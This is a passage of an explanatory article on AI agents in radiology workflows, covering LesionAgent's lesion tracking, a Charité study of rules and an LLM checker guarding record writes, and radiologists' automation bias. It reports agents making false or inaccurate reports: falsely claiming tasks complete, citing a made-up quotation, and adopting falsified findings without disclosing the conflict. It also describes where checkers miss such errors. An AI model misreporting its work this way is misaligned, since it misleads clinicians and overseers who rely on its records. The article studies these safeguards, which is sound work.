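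That rule compares the new finding with a list of baseline findings, not with the baseline image. If VoxTell missed a 12 mm liver lesion at baseline, the list has no entry nearby and the rule labels the lesion as new, even if it is plainly visible on the old scan. VoxTell also sometimes marks normal anatomy or an outlying part of a known metastasis, and the rule labels these as new lesions too. According to *LesionAgent*, most false new lesions are ones that VoxTell missed at baseline.

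Because one new lesion is enough for progression, a small error rate per lesion becomes a large one per patient. Suppose a patient has five stable lesions, and a detector finds each of them 95% of the time, independently on each scan. The chance that it misses a given lesion at baseline and finds it at follow-up is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. The chance that this happens to at least one of the five is

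1 − (1 − 0.0475)⁵ ≈ 22%

With a detector that finds 80% of lesions, the chance of a false new lesion is 58%. In practice, a detector will often miss the same faint lesion twice, which lowers the risk. A software upgrade from the 80% detector to the 95% one between the two scans would raise the chance to about 65%, because the better detector would find lesions the old one had missed.

### How LesionAgent reads the scans

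In the main tests, LesionAgent's language model was Claude Opus 5.5. It operates the pipeline's three models and several others through 18 fixed tools and cannot write or run its own code.

At baseline, the agent looks at each lesion that VoxTell proposes and accepts or rejects it. It then pages through the whole scan for lesions that VoxTell missed. In one patient, it added a lung nodule that no detector had proposed. Every lesion it accepts goes into a registry, a table with a row for each lesion and a column for each visit. Each entry holds an outline of the lesion or a status such as "absent" or "too small to measure". If a baseline lesion has no entry for a later visit, the software lists it as unfinished, so the agent can't silently lose track of it.

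For each outline, the software obtains a second one from another model, nnInteractive, which outlines whatever lies at a given point. If the two outlines differ in length by more than 5 mm or 30%, whichever is larger, the software shows both to the agent, which chooses one. In one case the first outline included a blood vessel, and choosing the second reduced the error in length from 9.3 mm to 1.4 mm. However, nnInteractive starts from the centre of the first outline, so the comparison can't reveal that the first outline is in the wrong place, the same weakness as in the VISTA3D example.

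Separate checks look for that kind of mistake at follow-up. The software flags an outline if it is empty, has more than tripled in volume, or misses the position that the alignment predicts. The fixed pipeline treats an empty outline as a sign that the lesion has disappeared. In a test on 960 comparisons from another collection called DeepLesion, LongiTrack alone returned an empty outline 20% of the time, although the lesion was there. LesionAgent, which uses LongiTrack, did so in 0.2% of cases because it searched the surrounding area when the first attempt failed.

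After this tracking, VoxTell searches the follow-up scan for findings outside the known lesions. Before the agent can record a finding as a new lesion, the software shows the agent the finding next to the same position on the baseline scan. It also lists reasons for doubt, such as a length below 10 mm or a baseline finding nearby. If any reason applies, the agent has to write down why it is still certain that the lesion is new.

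If the lesion is already visible on the baseline scan, the agent outlines it there and links the two outlines as one lesion. This corrects the baseline list as well as the current report, so the same lesion won't look new at the next visit. If the finding is too small or unclear, the agent records it as uncertain and waits for the next scan.

Unlike the three checkpoints in the nodule example, this one has its own source of information, the baseline image, which still shows the lesion the detector missed. Its weak point is that the same language model proposes the new lesion, reviews the comparison and writes the justification. The tool requires this justification, but nothing in its description suggests that it can assess whether it is sound.

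The agent can also ask a clinician a question, which the clinician answers by saying yes or no, picking an option or clicking on the lesion. If nobody answers within a time limit, the agent decides by itself. Finally, an ordinary program measures the outlines, adds up the diameters and applies the RECIST rules, so the language model never calculates a number or chooses the category. The program also prompts the agent to look again if the sum is within 5 mm of a threshold or if progression depends on one new lesion.

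### False progressions fell from 33 to 2

The 56 follow-ups came from two public collections. HCUCH covers 14 patients with seven types of cancer and includes a radiologist's measurements for 23 follow-ups. TumorMap-Lung has 33 lung cancer patients, each with one scan before immunotherapy and one after it began. Two further collections, with 15 and 11 patients, were used only to test whether the systems could find, track and measure lesions. In all the tests, the developers loaded every scan in advance, so a failed archive search could not occur.

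The count of 33 may be somewhat too high. The HCUCH radiologists recorded only their target lesions, so the reference answer can never be "progression because of a new lesion". Any real new lesion the pipeline found in those patients would therefore count as a false progression. The TumorMap experts outlined only lung tumours of at least 1 cm, which creates the same problem for new lesions elsewhere in the chest. This scoring favours a system that seldom reports new lesions. Even so, it is unlikely that most of the pipeline's 33 were real, since it also mistook normal anatomy for tumours.

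On HCUCH, LesionAgent agreed with the radiologist's category at 20 of 23 follow-ups, including all four that involved a response or a progression. The other 19 were stable, so a program that always answered "stable disease" would have agreed at 19. The developers therefore also calculated balanced accuracy, which is the average of the agreement rates for each category. LesionAgent scored 95% and the fixed pipeline scored 40%, while the program that always answers "stable disease" would score 33%.

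The developers wrote and refined the agent's instructions on HCUCH, so its results there are probably optimistic. On TumorMap, its balanced accuracy was 79%, and it missed five of the 11 progressions. In two of those five, it detected a possible new lesion but left it to be confirmed on the next scan, which the collection doesn't include.

Such caution is in line with RECIST, but it can delay a correct diagnosis. *A call for objectivity*, which lists changes that radiologists would like to see in RECIST, describes a woman with breast cancer whose scan at week 40 showed a new 7 mm spot in the liver. The readers considered it suspicious but not definite. By week 48 it measured 14 mm and counted as progression, and a biopsy confirmed a metastasis. A system that called every such spot progression would have identified this patient's progression eight weeks earlier, but it would have been wrong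 about many other patients.

The developers ran LesionAgent three times on all 33 TumorMap patients, and it gave the same category every time for 26 of them. It was wrong about six patients in all three runs, so a hospital could not rely on repeated runs to expose its mistakes.

The agent's questions to clinicians look more promising. It asked 19 questions in 50 automatic reads, which the developers left unanswered to test it alone. In four of its 11 wrong results across the two collections, it had asked about the point that decided the outcome. In one, the sum was 0.7 mm short of progression, and the agent had asked whether a growing patch in the lung was tumour or inflammation from radiotherapy. No one has yet tested how much a radiologist's answers would improve the results.

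### Which parts of the system made the difference

The developers removed or replaced parts of LesionAgent and ran it again on HCUCH. They also gave the same language model and image-analysis models to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without LesionAgent's "harness" (its registry, checks, instructions and rule program).

Detection is given as an F1 score, which combines recall, the share of real lesions that a system finds, with precision, the share of its findings that are real:

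F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Version | Detection (F1) | Balanced accuracy of category | Tool calls per read | Cost per read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LesionAgent | 78% | 95% | 101 | $2.70 |
| Language model applies the RECIST rules itself | 78% | 79% | 101 | $2.70 |
| No written instructions | 68% | 95% | 60 | $1.30 |
| No self-checking | 76% | 91% | 42 | $0.80 |
| No image-analysis models | 36% | 61% | 65 | $1.90 |
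| Qwen3.8 instead of Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 62% | 169 | $0.40 |
| Claude Code with the same image-analysis models | 41% | 93% | 61 | $1.60 |
| Fixed pipeline | 62% | 40% | – | $0 |

*LesionAgent* attributes the system's success to the harness rather than the language model. For finding lesions, the table supports this. Claude Code found far fewer lesions with the same models, while the smaller Qwen3.8, which a hospital can run on its own computers, came close to Claude Opus 5.5 inside the harness. For the category, the evidence points the other way. Qwen3.8 scored 62% with the full harness, and Claude Code scored 93% without it. (The developers did use their rule program to turn Claude Code's measurements into a category, which will have helped.)

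Part of the gap in detection comes from how thorough each system was. In a patient with many lung metastases, Claude Code noted them but measured only eight lesions in the lungs and liver, which was enough to determine the category. This shortcut is sensible for a single report but risky for a series, because a later comparison can mistake a lesion missing from the baseline list for a new one.

When the language model applied the rules itself, accuracy fell from 95% to 79%, partly because it counted small spots as new lesions the first time it detected them. This is a strong argument for having an ordinary program assign the category. But the program relies on the agent's judgement of what is new, so if the agent wrongly calls a lesion new, the program will apply the rules correctly and still report progression that hasn't happened.

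The table can't show how much the side-by-side comparison with the baseline contributed, because no version of the system lacks that check alone. Removing all self-checking, including the images the agent uses to verify its work, lowered accuracy by only four points, equivalent to about two of the 19 stable follow-ups. The agent also has written instructions to distrust small first-time findings, which may have compensated for the missing checks. HCUCH is also the wrong collection for this question because its reference answers contain no new lesions. A better test would remove only the baseline comparison, use patients with both real and false new lesions, and count the errors in each direction.

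The checks are cheap compared with a course of cancer treatment. They add about 60 tool calls and $1.90 to each read.

### Radiologists also disagree about new lesions

Radiologists make the same kind of error even when they have all the scans. Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues (2026), in *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?*, analysed five lung cancer trials in which two experienced radiologists independently read every patient's scans. The two radiologists disagreed about whether or when the cancer had progressed in 39.3% of 1,718 patients. New lesions alone caused 41.4% of these disagreements, more than any other part of RECIST.

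A third radiologist settled each dispute and accepted the progression in 62.5% of them. When the dispute was only about a new lesion, the third radiologist accepted 88.4% of those in lymph nodes but 40.6% of those in the lungs. Inflammation is common in the lungs of these patients and can look like a tumour. The third radiologist could also be wrong, as Beaumont and colleagues acknowledge, so the figures measure disagreement better than they measure error.

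About half of the disputes concerned timing, and in most of those one radiologist reported progression one visit later than the other. Waiting for a second scan to confirm a doubtful lesion would produce this pattern. Progression was most likely to be upheld when it was based on several signs, such as a new lesion together with growth in the targets. This supports LesionAgent's rule of looking again when a single new lesion decides the category.

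Some lesions are wrongly called new because a scan in the middle of the series was poor. Schwartz, Litière and colleagues (2016), in *RECIST 1.1*, show a patient whose liver metastases were visible at baseline, seemed to vanish at the third cycle of treatment and "reappeared" at the fifth. They had been there throughout, but the image at the third cycle was too poor to show them. Anyone who compared only the scans from the third and fifth cycles would have reported new lesions and progression, a mistake that the baseline scan reveals.

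*Three scans are better than two for follow up* (2024) describes software that applies this principle by comparing three or more consecutive scans to find lesions that someone overlooked or matched wrongly. When the researchers rechecked lesions that people had marked by hand, they found 120 missed lesions and 20 misidentified ones in 31 of 67 patient studies. LesionAgent checks the baseline scan, but a hospital with a longer series could use every earlier scan.

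Radiologists also differ over which lesions to measure. AuntMinnie's *CT tumor evaluation criteria may need to be reworked* describes a study of 316 patients in which at least three radiologists read each patient's scans. They chose the same targets in only about 41% of patients, according to the figure *LesionAgent* cites. LesionAgent picked 17 of the 25 targets that the HCUCH radiologists had chosen. The two figures are not comparable because the first counts whole sets of targets and the second counts single lesions. *Image registration improves inter-reader agreement of objective response in CT assessment* reports that senior radiologists disagreed about the final category for 5 of 30 patients with pancreatic cancer, and junior radiologists for about 12.

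The most direct comparison between LesionAgent and radiologists used 436 lung screening CTs, each already read by four radiologists. For nodules of at least 10 mm, the agent measured length about as accurately as the radiologists did, with a typical error of 4.2 mm against their 4.1 mm. It raised half as many false alarms, 0.07 per scan against 0.14. But it found only 67% of the nodules, while the radiologists found 83%.

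That shortfall is one reason the developers describe LesionAgent as a research system that nobody has validated for clinical use. They also warn that radiologists may trust a report too much because it looks complete. Of every 100 such nodules on a first scan, the agent would leave about 33 off its list, compared with 17 for a radiologist. A reader who checks the list but not the old image could mistake any of the omitted nodules for a new one on the next scan.

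## The Charité experiment: checks applied before an agent writes to the record

LesionAgent checks only claims that a lesion is new. A hospital that lets agents write to its records would want to check their other statements too, and the action boundary is the last point where software can do this before the statements enter the record. In October 2026, researchers at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, tested two such checks on six language models in a simulated radiology department. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.4% of episodes ended with a high-severity error when only basic permissions restricted the agents. Fixed rules lowered this to 16.7%, and rules plus a second language model to 13.2%.

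### Three tasks in a simulated record

The agents handled text, not images. The simulated record held reports, letters and a log of events such as telephone calls and completed scans. The agents had three tasks:

- For one examination, summarise what it found, whether the report is final, whether the referring doctor can see it, and whether anyone has told that doctor about the finding in person.
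- Draft the radiology section for a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists discuss a cancer patient's treatment.
- Update the status of a follow-up that a radiologist recommended, for example to "scheduled", "performed" or "open".

In each task, the correct response is sometimes to ask a person a question, which the study calls a clarification request. Every agent also had instructions not to treat a missing record as proof that something didn't happen. If the log shows no telephone call, the agent should write "communication not documented" rather than that nobody called. The same distinction was needed for scans in the nodule example.

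The agents had to enter their findings as structured statements. Each statement named the finding, the side of the body, the patient and the examination, cited a source, and gave a certainty from −3 (definitely absent) to +3 (definitely present). The agent also chose a time status: new, pre-existing, stable, progressive, regressive or unknown. The list of five labels had no "unknown" option, which made the nodule more likely to be labelled "new".

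The researchers wrote 48 cases, 16 per task, with help from Claude Opus 5.5, and three radiologists revised and approved them. For 43 cases they added a second version, with a misleading statement in a letter, a referral or an outside report. Each of the six models worked through all 91 versions under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 episodes.

| Type of misleading information | Cases | Example |
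|---|---|---|
| An older finding that could pass for a current one | 4 | A CT from two days ago showed no clot in the lungs, but an AI alert on today's scan suggests one |
| Background that hints at when something began | 4 | A fall three weeks ago, in a patient with acute bleeding inside the skull |
| An outside description that contradicts the department's report | 7 | An outside report calls an adrenal mass probably benign, but the department recommends more tests |
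| A third party's statement without evidence | 9 | The patient says an MRI elsewhere was normal, but there is no report |
| An earlier examination or diagnosis that someone merely mentions | 7 | The referrer writes "known pulmonary embolism", but no earlier images are available |
| A wrong side, spinal level or liver segment | 6 | A letter puts a collapsed lung on the left, but the report puts it on the right |
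| Information about another lesion or examination | 6 | Someone telephoned about yesterday's X-ray, but not about today's CT |

The cases closest to the nodule example are those in which someone only mentions an earlier examination or diagnosis. In one, the referring doctor describes a new lung nodule as "known". The study treats such a remark as potentially misleading because nothing in the record supports it. In the nodule example, however, a doctor who wrote "known nodule" would be right and the department's report would be wrong. An agent that sees only the record may be unable to tell these two situations apart, so it should ask someone in both. The study accepts a referrer's explicit remark as support for "pre-existing" but not for "stable", which is a reasonable compromise.

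### What counts as a high-severity error

A high-severity error has an immediate consequence for the patient, such as recording the wrong side for a lesion that needs treatment or excluding a finding that is present. Recording an urgent finding as communicated without evidence that it was can also count. A program compared each agent's stored statements with a reference that the radiologists had approved, ignoring attempts blocked by a safeguard.

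High-severity errors also include closing a task without sending a required clarification request, even if everything the agent wrote is true. In a separate analysis, Eminovic and colleagues counted such an error as medium severity if the agent had at least named the open issue. This lowered the average high-severity rate without safeguards across the six models from 19.4% to about 12%.

However, a wrong time status counts as only a medium error if it has no immediate consequence. Wrongly calling a 7 mm nodule "new" leads to a CT in three months, so this error would probably count as medium and be left out of the main result.

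### How the rules and the checker work

With permissions only, the system checked basic facts, such as whether the patient exists and whether the agent may use the tool. The second level of protection added 11 rules, which ordinary software applied to every proposed entry. Five rules concern sources. Every clinical statement must cite a source that exists, is accessible to the agent, belongs to the same patient and examination, and is the current version unless the agent marks the statement as historical. Five others concern status. For example, an agent can record a telephone call only if the log contains a call about the same matter, and the software rejects any kind of status claim it has no check for. The remaining rule limits who may receive the agent's work.

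The rules can confirm that a report belongs to the right patient, but not that it supports what the agent wrote, because they do not interpret the text of a source.

The third level added a language model, Gemma-4-31B, to do that part. It ran on the institution's own server and reviewed each entry that had passed the rules. It received the proposed entry and every document the agent could have opened, including those the agent had not cited. It judged whether the sources supported the entry's certainty, time status and any negation, and whether they contradicted each other. The model also looked for important omissions when the agent closed the task or forwarded its work. A blocked entry went back to the agent with a reason, and the agent could revise it up to two times.

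In the study's main example, a patient had a CT to follow up a known aortic aneurysm. The scan unexpectedly showed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, with signs of strain on the heart. The record also held an X-ray report from the day before, which described fluid around the right lung and noted that someone had reported it by phone. The log showed no call about the clot.

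The agent, GLM-5.3, spent nine steps reading and then tried to save its summary. It correctly recorded that nobody had documented a call about the clot. But it also listed the fluid seen on the X-ray as a finding from the current CT that someone had already communicated. A rule rejected the summary because the X-ray report belonged to a different examination. GLM-5.3 removed the statement about the fluid, sent an urgent request for someone to tell the referring doctor about the clot, and closed the task correctly. When run without the safeguards, GLM-5.3 closed this case and did not send the request.

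The software caught this mix-up by comparing two examination numbers, which requires no medical knowledge, but a second example required understanding the text. A follow-up CT showed that a lung nodule had grown from 12 mm to 17 mm, and the report recommended a biopsy. The patient's general practitioner wrote in a letter that, according to the patient, the nodule was stable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rightly disregarded the letter, but tried to record the work-up as completed, citing a quotation that does not appear in the report. Both a rule and the checker rejected the entry. The agent tried again with a genuine quotation and the same status, and only the checker rejected it, because the biopsy was still outstanding. The third attempt was correct.

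In another case, the agent removed the claim that a rule had rejected but left a related error in the record. The department's CT report was still a draft, an AI alert suggested a clot in the lungs, and an outside CT from two days earlier had shown none. The agent recorded the clot as "definitely absent" and called the report final. A rule rejected the word "final", so the agent deleted that claim and resubmitted the rest, which passed both the rules and the checker. The record therefore listed the clot as absent based on the older scan. Of the 170 episodes in which a safeguard justifiably blocked something, 41 (24%) still ended with a high-severity error.

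### Errors fell by about a third

| | Permissions only | Rules | Rules and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity errors, all versions (95% interval) | 19.4% (12.7 to 26.2) | 16.7% (11.0 to 22.3) | 13.2% (8.0 to 18.4) |
| High-severity errors, clean versions | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| High-severity errors, misleading versions | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Task success | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |

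The intervals are wide because some cases are much harder than others. But each case ran under all three levels, so the researchers could estimate the change more precisely by comparing each case with itself. Rules and checker together lowered the rate by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5). The checker accounted for 3.5 points of this (0.7 to 6.3). The rules alone lowered the rate by an estimated 2.8 points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 0.5, so their effect is less certain.

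These estimates combine all six models. The planned analysis treated each model separately, and none showed a clear reduction. I still find the combined reduction believable because it remained when the researchers left out any one model.

| Model | Permissions only | Rules | Rules and checker | Task success, permissions only → rules and checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.2% | 77.1% → 77.1% |
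| GPT-6.1-Sol | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.6% | 61.5% → 67.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.8% | 15.6% | 11.5% | 57.3% → 57.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.9% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 60.4% → 63.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.9% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 55.2% → 60.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 14.6% | 49.0% → 63.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 made fewer high-severity errors without safeguards than any other model made with them. A hospital would therefore gain more from choosing a good model than from adding these checks to a weak one. The comparison may overstate Claude's advantage somewhat, because a model from the same family helped draft the cases.

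The safeguards helped less with medium-severity errors, which probably include a false "new". Averaged over the models, the share of episodes with a medium- or high-severity error fell only from about 36% to 31%, and the share whose worst error was medium rose slightly, from about 17% to 18%. Some of these were probably high-severity errors that the safeguards had reduced to medium ones, and many medium errors have nothing to do with time. Still, the result gives little reason to expect the safeguards to catch a false "new".

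These percentages cannot serve as estimates for a real hospital. The cases were invented, written in German, and had no images. No independent radiologist checked the program's scoring of the agents' work. No radiologist reviewed the entries before they counted as written either, so the study measures what an agent would send to a human reviewer, not what the reviewer would approve. The commercial models ran only once at each level of protection. The two models that ran on local computers repeated the whole test three times, and repeat runs agreed in 87.5% to 89.3% of episodes.

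### Why another test of rules reached zero

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University reported a far larger effect from rules in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They tested GPT-5 on the 300 MedAgentBench tasks with a set of safety requirements for the simulated health record. Adding rules cut the share of tasks in which the agent broke at least one enforceable requirement from 23% to zero.

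Hong and colleagues got zero because they counted only violations that their rules could detect, and the rules blocked all of those. They judged that rules could enforce 34 of the 57 requirements that applied to the agent, and they implemented 23. They thought rules could not enforce some kinds of requirement, including "No fabricated information". The Charité researchers found a much smaller reduction because they counted errors against a separate reference, whether or not a rule could detect them.

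According to both studies, rules need not hinder the agent. In the Carnegie Mellon test, the agent completed 67% of the tasks with rules and 59% without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rejection with a clear reason lets the agent try again instead of finishing with a wrong result, as GLM-5.3 did after the X-ray mix-up.

### Where the errors occurred

Of the 502 high-severity violations in the Charité study, 30% involved a certainty or negation that the sources did not support, and 26% were unsupported claims that the task was complete. Eminovic and colleagues traced 45% of the violations to the writing of the summary, draft or status, 55% to the closing report and none to retrieval.

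Only stored or forwarded content could count as a violation, so the zero for retrieval doesn't show that the agents searched well. The effect of a poor search would appear later, when the agent wrote something based on it. The 55% for the closing report also needs careful interpretation, because it includes every violation that the researchers could not link to a particular action.

In other settings, agents often close tasks wrongly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents said with the actual state of the software they were operating. Among agent designs that announce completion, the agent claimed success in 75.8% of failures on one set of tasks with everyday apps. Language models that graded the work tended to accept a confident closing message. A checker at the action boundary should therefore judge completion from the stored entries and requests,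 which the Charité checker did receive, rather than from the agent's account of them.

The study was too small to rank the three tasks, because the researchers expected the estimate for each to be uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. Results also varied widely between cases. Without safeguards, no model made a high-severity error in 21 of the 48 cases, but all six did in three others.

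Two cases about an adrenal mass suggest one reason: the agents coped badly when a document was missing, though they coped well when two documents disagreed. In the first case, an outside report called the mass probably benign, while the department's own report recommended more tests. Agents opened the outside report in 11 of 12 episodes, and none adopted its conclusion. In the second, a letter recorded the patient's statement that an MRI done elsewhere was normal. There was no report of that MRI, so the correct response was to leave the question open and ask. Four of the six models made a high-severity error without safeguards, and three still did with both safeguards in place. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a missing document also caused the error in the nodule example.

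### Two out of three blocks were unnecessary

A block is unnecessary if the entry it stopped was acceptable according to the reference. With rules alone, 125 of 196 blocks (64%) were unnecessary, compared with 404 of 595 (68%) with rules and the checker. About half of the unnecessary blocks in the rules-only runs came from the rule that rejects any kind of status claim that has no defined check, mostly when an agent tried to state that its work was complete. A hospital could probably avoid many of these blocks by defining the missing checks.

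Each level of protection covered 546 episodes, so a reduction of 6.2 points means about 34 fewer episodes with a high-severity error. There were roughly 12 unnecessary blocks for each episode that the safeguards kept free of such an error. Given the interval around the 6.2 points, the true ratio could be from about 8 to 25.

In the simulation, an unnecessary block did little harm. The agent revised its entry and continued, and task success did not fall detectably. The rules raised success by an estimated 3.3 points (95% interval −1.5 to 8.1), and the checker raised it by a further 1.6 points (−2.5 to 5.6). An episode counted as a success only if the agent finished without any violation, sent every request the case required and did not bother anyone needlessly. Even with both safeguards, about 35% of episodes failed.

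With the checks, MiniMax M3's tool calls per episode rose from 9.0 to 12.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 9.6 to 10.5. These revisions add little work for software, but if a hospital sent every blocked entry to a person, about two thirds of the entries staff reviewed would have nothing wrong with them. Staff might then start to approve blocked entries without reading them closely.

The ratio of correct to unnecessary blocks was worst for the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Over 91 episodes, the two safeguards blocked it correctly 15 times and unnecessarily 63 times, and its rate of high-severity errors fell by only one point. As models improve, an unchanged checker will catch fewer real errors for each false alarm.

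Safeguards can also prevent an error by keeping the agent from writing any entry. In the collapsed-lung case, they unnecessarily rejected MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent then sent a clarification request and finished. The episode contains no high-severity error, but the summary never reached the record.

### A stronger checker did not help

Eminovic and colleagues also replaced the checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, for the two agents that ran on local computers. The rate of high-severity errors was 18.2%, compared with 16.1% under the smaller checker, a difference that could easily be chance (95% interval −4.3 to 8.4 points). Blocks fell from 240 to 135, and the share that were justified was similar, at 28% and 32%.

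They conclude that the remaining errors come from misleading content that looks well supported, rather than from a weak checker. That may be right, but the trial doesn't prove it. The larger checker was more lenient, so it made only 38 justified blocks, compared with 76 by the smaller one. A stricter prompt might have given a different result, and each agent ran only once with the new checker.

### Misjudged or missed

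The agents opened the misleading document in 642 of the 774 episodes that contained one (83%). The share was the same whether or not the episode ended with a high-severity error. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the agents misjudged the information rather than missed it.

The equal shares are weak evidence for this. They mean that agents made a high-severity error in about 21% of episodes when they opened the document and about 20% when they didn't. If reading it were the main cause of error, the first figure should be higher. The comparison also mixes models, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol opened the document every time and MiniMax M3 did so in only 78 of 129 episodes. Many of these errors would probably have happened anyway, because the error rate without safeguards was 14.9% in the clean versions, compared with 25.0% in the misleading ones.

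The citations are better evidence that agents relied on the misleading document. Agents cited it as the source for 156 of the 268 high-severity violations in written statements (58%), so they evidently relied on it in those cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cited it for all 14 of its erroneous statements, but Qwen3.8-27B did so for only 30 of 78.

An agent's explanation may not show that it has misjudged something. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, agents assessed medical images and then received a false finding. Agents that adopted the false finding almost never mentioned that it conflicted with their own earlier reading. None did in ten of eleven groups, and 2 of 13 did in the other. One agent correctly described the diaphragm on a chest image as normally curved. After receiving a false finding attributed to a radiologist, it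 reported that the curve was lost and cited the image as evidence. A checker that read only the second explanation would see a confident description and no sign that the agent had changed its reading.

In the Charité study, a document counts as "missed" only if the agent could have opened it but didn't. The study's results therefore don't conflict with the retrieval failures in the tests on patient records, and they can't show how often an agent would overlook a scan because its search never returned it.

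### Why the checker cannot notice an absent scan

The Charité checker received more than the agent's citations, so it could catch an agent that ignored an available report. But it had access to the same record as the agent, so it would not receive a scan filed under a second patient number either. Applied to the nodule example, the design would probably work like this:

| What the accessible record contains | What the checker could notice |
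|---|---|
| Only the 2026 scan | "New" has no support, so the status should be "unknown" |
| The 2026 scan and the clear scan from 2022 | Nothing, because the sources support "new since 2022" |
| Both of those scans and a letter that mentions a CT in October 2024 | The letter refers to a scan that isn't there |
| A signed report that already calls the nodule new by comparison | Nothing, because the checker accepts a comparison in the report as proof |

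The letter would give the checker a clue, but the checker might not use it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well language models notice omissions. They gave eight checker designs the transcript of a consultation and two versions of the clinical note, one correct and one with a single error. Each checker judged the two versions separately. The checkers rated the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

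The transcript given to these checkers contained the missing fact. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the correct ones. That catch rate is still low, but comparing the scans mentioned in letters with the search results should be easier, because a list of examinations is shorter and more regular than a list of everything a patient said.

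*AbsenceBench* (Fu et al., 2025) found that language models also detect omissions much better when a placeholder marks the gap. An archive could supply one by returning "chest CT, October 2024, images not available" instead of leaving the scan out of the list. But it can only do this if an index links the scan to the patient, and in the nodule example no such link exists.

Eminovic and colleagues propose placing their safeguards where agents write to the reporting systems, and they note that reading would remain unchecked. Searching for earlier scans counts as reading, so the rules and the checker would not check the search that goes wrong in the nodule example. They would receive only its result, as a well-sourced statement about a 7 mm nodule.

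## Checking the finished report: radiologist sign-off and automatic proofreading

A draft that passes software checks like those at the Charité still needs a radiologist's signature. Vendors count on this step. Aidoc, for example, intends First Read to preserve the radiologist's oversight and final approval, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. Researchers are also testing language models to proofread reports. Both kinds of check start from a finished report, which may not show that a search failed.

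### What the radiologist can see at sign-off

In the nodule example, the draft is consistent with itself and with the October 2026 scan, so a radiologist who checks only those two can't find the error. The radiologist would need the earlier scan, which isn't on the screen, to spot the draft's one false statement.

The radiologist's viewing software usually runs its own search for earlier scans, which can be a safeguard. If the agent searched only the past 18 months, or used the wrong name for the examination, the viewer might still list the 2024 CT beside the new one. But if the viewer searches under the same patient number as the agent, it will miss the scan too. The radiologist then has two empty results that seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same gap in the records.

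### Experiments with wrong AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the breast imaging counterpart of Lung-RADS. With each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product and made its first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

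| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare radiologists' accuracy with wrong advice to their accuracy with correct advice, so they probably overstate the harm relative to reading without advice. Even so, very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the advice was wrong.

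Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless vessel variation as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups were tiny, but the result makes sense because a specialist who knows the normal variants can recognize one and reject the AI's mark.

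Incorrect AI feedback may also mislead readers less if they interpret the examination first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted examinations before they saw any AI feedback, and could then change their answers. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students. These losses are far smaller than the gaps in the mammography experiment, perhaps because the participants had already committed to an answer, but the two studies also used different images and readers.

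Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist who studies how radiologists use AI, suggests this kind of double reading as one possible safeguard. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein explains that a wrong AI result can lead radiologists into errors on cases they got right without it. Bernstein's study of the two workflows measured blame rather than accuracy. Jurors sided with the patient more often when a radiologist who missed a disease had read the images only once, after seeing the AI's output. Reading twice takes longer, and Bernstein leaves each practice to decide whether the benefit justifies the extra time.

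A warning alone may not help much. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

A radiologist's confidence is also not a good sign that a draft is right. In a test of chest X-ray software with five radiologists, four became more confident and three became faster, but overall accuracy did not improve, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*. For some combinations of radiologist and software, accuracy on lung nodules fell because of false alarms. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed their confidence but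 not the BI-RADS category, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

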